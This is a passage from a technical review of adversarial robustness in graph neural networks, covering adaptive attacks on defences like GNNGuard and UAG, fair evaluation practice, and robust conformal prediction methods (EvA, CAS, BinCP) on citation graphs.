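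Well-connected nodes seem robust here partly because every target faces the same number of changes. When Mujkanovic and colleagues made the number of changes proportional to the target's number of links, the attack's success rate no longer depended on how many links the target had. One change to a node with one link was about as effective as five changes to a node with five. A defence tested on well-connected nodes with a fixed number of changes can therefore look stronger than it is, because the attack is weak.

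Ngo and colleagues found that choosing each model's settings by validation also changed success rates, by about five points on average and by up to 19. On Cora and Citeseer, models with settings chosen this way were generally more vulnerable.

### GNNGuard: strong in one study, weak in the other

GNNGuard, which doesn't use predictive uncertainty, was the benchmark's most robust defence on the citation graphs. It compares the current descriptions of two linked nodes, removes the edge if their similarity is below 0.1, and otherwise gives more weight to more similar neighbours. With one changed edge on Cora, the evasion attack PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 32% of the targets, compared with 8% for GNNGuard.

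Yet GNNGuard was among the five of seven defences in the 2022 study that did not keep an advantage under adaptive attack. The attacks designed for it added edges between nodes with very similar features, because the filter would leave those edges in place. They also deleted more edges than attacks on most other models. Attacks planned on an undefended GCN are not designed to avoid linking dissimilar nodes, so GNNGuard can remove many of the edges they add.

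Ngo and colleagues leave fully adaptive attacks out of scope because in practice neither side usually knows the other's method. This is reasonable, since the 8% is more informative than a worst-case estimate when the attacker doesn't know about GNNGuard. But a defender who relies on that figure assumes the attacker won't find out about GNNGuard, whose method and code are public.

They did run a version of PR-BCD that takes its gradients from the defended model, and report only marginal differences from the ordinary version. The defences may be robust to it, or the gradients may have been poor, since GNNGuard's usual code blocks gradients for the edges it removes. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to change this code for their attack.

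### The defences without an adaptive test

The 2022 survey of 49 defences includes UAG, UM-GNN and the variational GCN (VGCN), but none of these was among the seven attacked in the study. RGCN represents probabilistic weighting, the category that also includes UAG. Its failure is a reason to doubt UAG but doesn't show that UAG would fail too, because UAG measures uncertainty differently. For example, UAG's data uncertainty can respond to labels near a node, unlike RGCN's first-layer variances.

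UAG may well have weaknesses that its published tests couldn't reveal. Feng and colleagues tried several ways to combine model uncertainty and data uncertainty, and settled on the smaller of the two weights because it already performed well. But none of the attacks in their tests was designed to exploit this rule.

UM-GNN's student network ignores the graph's edges, so an adaptive evasion attack on them would be pointless. The informative tests would be a poisoning attack that tracks how each edge affects the student through the teacher, and an attack on the node features.

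### What a fair test would include

An adaptive test of a defence such as UAG should let gradients pass through the uncertainty estimate. Suppose the network adds up scores $s_u$ with weights $w_u$ that depend on uncertainty. If the attacker changes an edge $e$ slightly, the effect on the sum is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial e}\sum_u w_u s_u = \sum_u\left(w_u\,\frac{\partial s_u}{\partial e} + s_u\,\frac{\partial w_u}{\partial e}\right).$$

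An attack that treats the weights as constants omits the second term, so it wouldn't find the effect in the earlier example. There, an attacker made three true neighbours look uncertain, which lowered the weighted sum from 1.68 to −1.08 by changing only the weights and none of the scores.

UAG uses the smaller of two weights, which also makes a gradient-based attack harder because gradients pass only through the smaller one. The attacker could use a smooth approximation of the minimum during the search, then test the resulting graph with the exact minimum.

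Many uncertainty estimates also involve randomness, such as dropout or sampled graphs, so the attack should average its gradients over many random passes. Averaging 25 independent passes reduces the random error to a fifth of that from a single pass. The final test should use new random numbers, since Mujkanovic and colleagues found that some poisoning attacks on ProGNN worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. They solved this by choosing one of several separately trained networks at random at each step of the attack.

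A search that doesn't use gradients can test whether an attack's gradients are useful. The greedy search in the 2022 study tries every possible change to an edge at the target or its neighbours, keeps the most harmful one and repeats. It was often the strongest local attack. For a paper with four links in Cora-ML, each step tries about 12,400 changes. If a defence needs 20 dropout passes per prediction, each step takes almost 250,000 passes, so the search is practical for only a few targets.

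Testing a defence on graphs perturbed to attack other defences is an easier first step, and Mujkanovic and colleagues published a collection of graphs for this purpose. If any of them removes the defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust in the worst case. Passing the test proves much less, because SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs made to attack it, even though an attack designed for it breaks it completely.

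A fair test also needs the two controls suggested earlier for UAG, one with a fixed edge weight and one with shuffled uncertainty values. Each needs its own adaptive attack. If the controls were instead tested on a graph designed to defeat UAG, UAG would have the hardest test and might score lower than a control that is no more robust.

A network that uses only node features is another control for attacks on edges. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages where most linked pages belong to different classes, GNNGuard removed every edge, so no attack in the benchmark changed any prediction. Any network that ignores the edges would be just as robust to these attacks. For attacks on features, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest as a control a method that spreads the known labels along the edges and ignores the features.

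Every result should be reported with clean accuracy, because the benchmark's misclassification rates count only targets that the network classified correctly before the attack. Suppose one network classifies 85% of nodes correctly and an attack causes it to misclassify 30% of those, while another classifies 60% correctly and the attack causes it to misclassify only 5% of those. The second network looks six times as robust by this measure, but after the attack it is right on 57% of nodes, compared with 59.5% for the first.

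## Can prediction sets keep their guarantees under attack?

None of the defences so far comes with a proof that its uncertainty stays reliable on an attacked graph. Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes, and guarantees that the set contains the true class with a probability the defender chooses. This guarantee holds on a clean graph for any network, even an inaccurate one, but an attacker can break it by changing edges. Corrected methods can restore it within a fixed attack budget, although their published tests on graphs leave out the most realistic attacks.

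### How conformal prediction works

The defender sets aside some labelled nodes that the network hasn't trained on, called *calibration nodes*. Each gets a score, most simply the probability that the network gives to the node's true class. Suppose nine calibration nodes score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.40 and 0.15. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.40. The prediction set for a new node contains every class with a probability of at least 0.40.

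The 80% comes from counting ranks. If the new node is no different from the calibration nodes, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks among the ten scores. The set misses the true class only if that score has one of the two lowest ranks, which happens two times in ten. In general, with $n$ calibration nodes and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score with $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, and

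$$P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(x)$ is the prediction set and $y$ the true class.

A new paper might have class probabilities (0.42, 0.38, 0.20) and a prediction set containing only the first class, which is the true one. If an attacker adds an edge that changes the probabilities to (0.35, 0.45, 0.20), the set then contains only the second class. A defender would normally read a set with one label as a sign of certainty, so this is another confident error.

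The 80% coverage is also an average over possible choices of calibration nodes. With only nine calibration nodes, the coverage for a particular choice typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points. With 100 calibration nodes and a 90% target, the typical difference is about 3 points.

### What an edge change breaks

The counting argument needs the calibration nodes and the new node to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the joint probability of their data. Nodes in a citation graph aren't independent, but exchangeability is a weaker condition. It can hold on a clean graph if the defender draws the calibration nodes at random from the nodes outside the training set and the network treats them the same way as the test nodes. Two papers from 2023, *Conformal Prediction Sets for Graph Neural Networks* and *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized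 Graph Neural Networks*, extended the guarantee to node classification on this basis. If the graph grows later, the defender has to recompute the calibration scores on the larger graph, because new edges can change them.

When an attacker targets particular test nodes and chooses edges to lower their scores, those nodes become systematically different from the calibration nodes. A test node's score is then no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores.

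A false edge can also act through the calibration nodes. Suppose an attacker's edge raises one calibration score from 0.40 to 0.55, for instance by linking that node to others of its own class. The second-lowest score is now 0.52, so the threshold rises to 0.52. The paper with probabilities (0.42, 0.38, 0.20) loses its true label even if its own probabilities haven't changed. (Its set is now empty.)

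An attack that damages calibration and test nodes equally would not change coverage. If it halved every score, the threshold would fall to 0.20 and the paper's true class would score 0.21, just enough to stay in the set. Low accuracy therefore doesn't imply low coverage. To break the guarantee, the attacker has to make the two groups differ.

### EvA: searching for edges that reduce coverage

Coverage is an awkward target for gradient attacks, since it depends on a ranking and a yes-or-no comparison. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, avoid gradients and use an evolutionary search, which needs only the network's outputs:

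1. It starts with 1,024 random lists of edge changes, each within the budget.
2. It applies each list to the graph, runs the network and measures the result, such as accuracy or coverage.
3. It repeatedly draws two lists and keeps the better one as a parent, then joins parts of different parents into new lists.
4. It replaces a few of the changes at random, choosing edges with at least one end at a node under attack, and returns to step 2.

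With the usual 500 rounds, the search evaluates about half a million altered graphs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries may be unrealistic for some attackers.

The attack happens at prediction time, in an *inductive* setting, where the network trains on only part of the graph and receives the rest later. The budget limits how many edges the attacker can change, and is a percentage of the edges connected to the attacked nodes, not of all edges in the graph. If the attacked nodes are a random tenth of Cora-ML, they are connected to about 1,500 of its 7,981 edges, and a budget of 5% allows around 76 changes.

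The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% before the attack. In the version with a local limit, the attack can't increase any node's number of links by more than half.

| Attack | 2% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| EvA with local limit | 69.8% | 60.2% | 56.1% | 52.9% |
| EvA | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 35.4% |

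With the same 5% budget, EvA lowers accuracy by nearly twice as much as PR-BCD, one of the strongest attacks in the earlier comparisons. Defences that looked robust to gradient attacks may therefore be weaker than they seemed.

To attack coverage, EvA minimises the share of attacked nodes whose prediction set contains the true class. The attacker doesn't know which calibration nodes the defender will draw, so the search uses all the unlabelled nodes instead. Since the defender draws from these nodes at random, the attack should work about as well on whichever subset is drawn. The attack assumes a strong attacker, because calculating coverage requires the true classes of both the attacked nodes and the unlabelled nodes used for calibration in the search.

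Akhondzadeh and colleagues plot coverage and set size on Cora-ML but don't list the values. Coverage fell quickly as the attack budget grew, though more slowly for a GCN with adversarial training. When they changed the objective to maximize set size, the attack worked on both networks. They believe their attack is the only edge attack so far that breaks conformal prediction for inductive GNNs.

### Lowering the threshold in advance

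A defender can allow for an attack by calculating how far it could lower a score and reducing the threshold accordingly. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) does this in three steps.

The first step uses randomized smoothing to average the scores over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat s(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(\xi(x),y)\bigr],$$

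where $\xi(x)$ is a noisy copy of $x$. For binary data such as word lists, the noise adds and deletes entries at random. An attacker's small change makes some noisy copies more likely and others less so, but the copies of the clean and the attacked input still overlap, so the average can't change abruptly.

The second step calculates a lower bound $\underline{s}(x_i,y_i)$ on each calibration node's smoothed score under any attack within the budget. The third step sets the new threshold $\underline{q}$ to the $k$-th lowest of these bounds.

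To see why this works, compare the calibration nodes with the new node *before* the attack. Their lower bounds are exchangeable, so the new node's bound reaches the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Its attacked score can't be below its own bound. For the attacked input $\tilde x$, this gives

$$\hat s(\tilde x,y) \ge \underline{s}(x,y) \ge \underline{q},$$

where the first inequality always holds within the budget and the second holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

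If the nine scores in the example are smoothed scores and the budget lets an attacker lower any of them by at most 0.10, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The attacked paper with probabilities (0.35, 0.45, 0.20) now gets a set with the first two classes, which includes the true one. But the clean version, with (0.42, 0.38, 0.20), also gets two classes instead of one, so the protection makes the set larger even without an attack.

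A tighter bound gives smaller prediction sets. An earlier method, RSCP, computes its bound from only the average score over the noisy copies, while CAS, the method by Zargarbashi and colleagues, uses the whole distribution of scores. Suppose the average is 0.5. Half the copies might score 1 and the other half 0, in which case an attack could lower the average by making the high-scoring copies rare. But if every copy scores 0.5, changing how often each copy occurs can't affect the average. Because both cases have the same average, RSCP's bound must always allow for the first.

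On Cora-ML, CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every budget. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the improvement at larger budgets as twofold or even threefold on some datasets, including Cora-ML. However, these results use averages estimated from 10,000 noisy copies without correcting for sampling error, so the guarantee is exact only as the number of copies goes to infinity.

### One bound instead of hundreds

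Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, simplify the calculation. Their method, BinCP, doesn't average the scores but counts how many noisy copies pass a cut-off $\tau$. For Cora-ML, it accepts a label if at least 90% of the copies give it a score of $\tau$ or more, and it sets $\tau$ so that the required share of calibration nodes accept their true label. (The 90% of copies is separate from the target coverage, which happens to be 90% as well.)

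The defender then needs a single bound. If 90% of the copies pass for the clean input, what is the smallest share that could pass after an attack? In the Cora-ML experiment, the noise adds each missing word with probability 0.01 and deletes each existing word with probability 0.6. Suppose an attacker adds one word to a paper. Before the attack, 99% of the noisy copies lack this word, and afterwards only 60% do. In the worst case, every copy that passed the cut-off lacks the word, so the share that passes falls to

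$$0.9 \times \frac{0.60}{0.99} \approx 0.545.$$

The same reasoning gives the other bounds in this table, which are calculated from the published noise settings and leave out the correction for sampling error:

| Change allowed to the attacker | Smallest share of copies that still pass |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| One word deleted | 0.835 |
| Two words deleted | 0.728 |
| Three words deleted | 0.551 |
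| One word added | 0.545 |
| One word added and three deleted | 0.346 |

To protect against one added word, BinCP therefore accepts every label that passes in at least 54.5% of the copies instead of 90%. Adding one word weakens the guarantee about as much as deleting three, because the noise rarely adds a given word but often deletes one. The bound holds for any network, so a real attack would usually do less damage than the bound allows.

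With 2,000 noisy copies and a correction for sampling error, BinCP gave smaller sets than CAS on Cora-ML against attacks that added up to one attribute and deleted up to three. Using more copies made CAS's sets considerably smaller but hardly changed BinCP's. BinCP counts passes, which is easier to do accurately with few samples than estimating a whole distribution of scores, as CAS does.

### Why the graph problem is still open

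BinCP's test on Cora-ML perturbs node attributes, not edges. It uses the transductive setting, where the defender trains and calibrates on the clean graph before the attack. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that the defender could then resist any attack by remembering the clean graph, so the experiment is useful for comparing BinCP with CAS but doesn't show how safe either would be in practice.

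In the inductive setting, the defender has to recompute the calibration scores when new nodes arrive, and an attacker's edges can then affect the calibration nodes through message passing. The proof above assumes clean calibration scores. In the example, the defender calculated a threshold of 0.30 from the original nine scores. If an attack first raises the score of 0.40 to 0.55, the same correction of 0.10 gives a threshold of 0.42, and the attacked paper's true class, with a score of 0.35, drops out of the prediction set again. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski leave this case to future work, but EvA attacks essentially this case.

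Smoothing over edges also makes classification harder for the network than smoothing over words does. In a separate experiment, Akhondzadeh and colleagues used noise that leaves a copy of Cora-ML with around 4,800 of its real edges and around 3,900 false ones. The bounds can be useful only if the network classifies well on such graphs.

In that experiment, EvA also attacked the proofs of robustness that smoothing provides for single predictions. It reduced the number of nodes with such a proof, while the smoothed network's accuracy stayed the same.

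### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker can also corrupt the calibration data directly. Suppose the calibration node with a score of 0.15 gets a false label to which the network assigns a probability of 0.80. The second-lowest score, which sets the threshold, then rises from 0.40 to 0.52. A defender who suspects at most one false label can search for the single label change that would lower the threshold most. Here, that change replaces one of the higher scores with a very low one, which returns the threshold to 0.40.

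Zargarbashi and colleagues solve this search exactly, for changes to the labels or the features of up to $k$ calibration points. They tested it on the CIFAR-10 photographs and not on a graph:

| Labels changed by the attacker | Coverage of ordinary sets | Coverage of corrected sets | Average size of corrected sets on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
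| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Protecting against one or two false labels makes the prediction sets only slightly larger. Protecting against feature changes enlarges them more if the attacker can change every calibration image. In that case, with the larger of two attack budgets per image, the average set contained 7.3 of the ten classes, compared with 1.8 if the attacker could change only three images.

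Neither correction addresses poisoned training data. This poisoning alone doesn't break coverage, because a badly trained network gets a low threshold and large sets. But the sets can become too large to use, or change in ways that suit the attacker. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) limits this by training separate classifiers on separate parts of the training data and combining their scores. It also splits the calibration data, builds one prediction set from each part, and keeps the classes that appear in a majority of the sets. If seven of nine sets contain the true class, an attacker has to corrupt at least three parts of the calibration data to remove it.

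The partition method was tested on image classification, where each image belongs to one part, so a poisoned image can affect only that part. In a graph, an edge can connect nodes in two parts and, through message passing, influence parts further away. Cutting the edges between parts would contain the damage, but it would also remove many of the citations that help a GNN classify nodes.

### What the guarantee costs

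The published set sizes for Cora-ML are in plots, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski list exact values for CIFAR-10. The table gives the average set size for a target coverage of 90%, with the same amount of noise throughout. The budget is the largest total change allowed to an image's pixels, measured as a distance.

| Budget | CAS | BinCP | Coverage of BinCP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 94.4% |
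| 0.25 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 97.2% |
| 0.50 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

At the largest budget, both methods return all ten classes for every image, so the guarantee holds but the sets contain no information. At smaller budgets, the sets cover more than 90% because they are larger than necessary for clean images.

Running the model on many noisy copies also takes time. On CIFAR-10, BinCP needs only about 150 copies, while CAS needs around 2,000 to avoid much larger sets. The delay is manageable for a small graph: a GCN that labels Cora-ML in 2.6 milliseconds, as in Stadler and colleagues' tests, would take about five seconds for 2,000 copies, not counting the time to generate the noise. On a graph with millions of nodes, or for a fraud detector that has to respond immediately, the delay could make the method impractical.

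The defender also has to choose the budget in advance. A guarantee against one added word does not cover two added words or a false edge. If the defender overestimates the attacker, the sets become needlessly large.

### Coverage is not accuracy

Even when an attack stays within the budget, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over nodes. Suppose 80% of papers have neighbours on their own subject and the sets cover 95% of these, but only 70% of the papers with mixed neighbourhoods. Overall coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but the papers most likely to need protection are covered much less often. Like the ECE, overall coverage hardly changes if an attacker targets only a few nodes.

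Robust sets are better in this respect, at least when the calibration data are clean and the bounds are exact. Any class in a node's uncorrected set on the clean graph is also in its robust set after an attack within the budget. An attacker who targets selected nodes therefore can't remove the true label from their robust sets if their uncorrected sets contained it. This guarantee doesn't cover nodes whose uncorrected sets missed the true label on the clean graph.

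The robust set also doesn't correct the prediction. In the example, the attacked paper gets a set with its first two classes, which removes the false certainty. But the wrong class still has the higher probability, 0.45 against 0.35, so a defender who has to pick one class and chooses the more probable one would still be wrong. Even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but with seven classes and a target of 90%, the sets would contain 6.3 classes on average and give the defender almost no information.

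Larger prediction sets may be enough for an attacker. The robust methods guarantee a minimum coverage but no maximum set size, and an attacker can use EvA to make sets larger. A fraudster who wants to avoid an automatic block, as in the earlier example, may only need to get "legitimate" into the set alongside "fraud". The set still contains the true label, so the guarantee holds.
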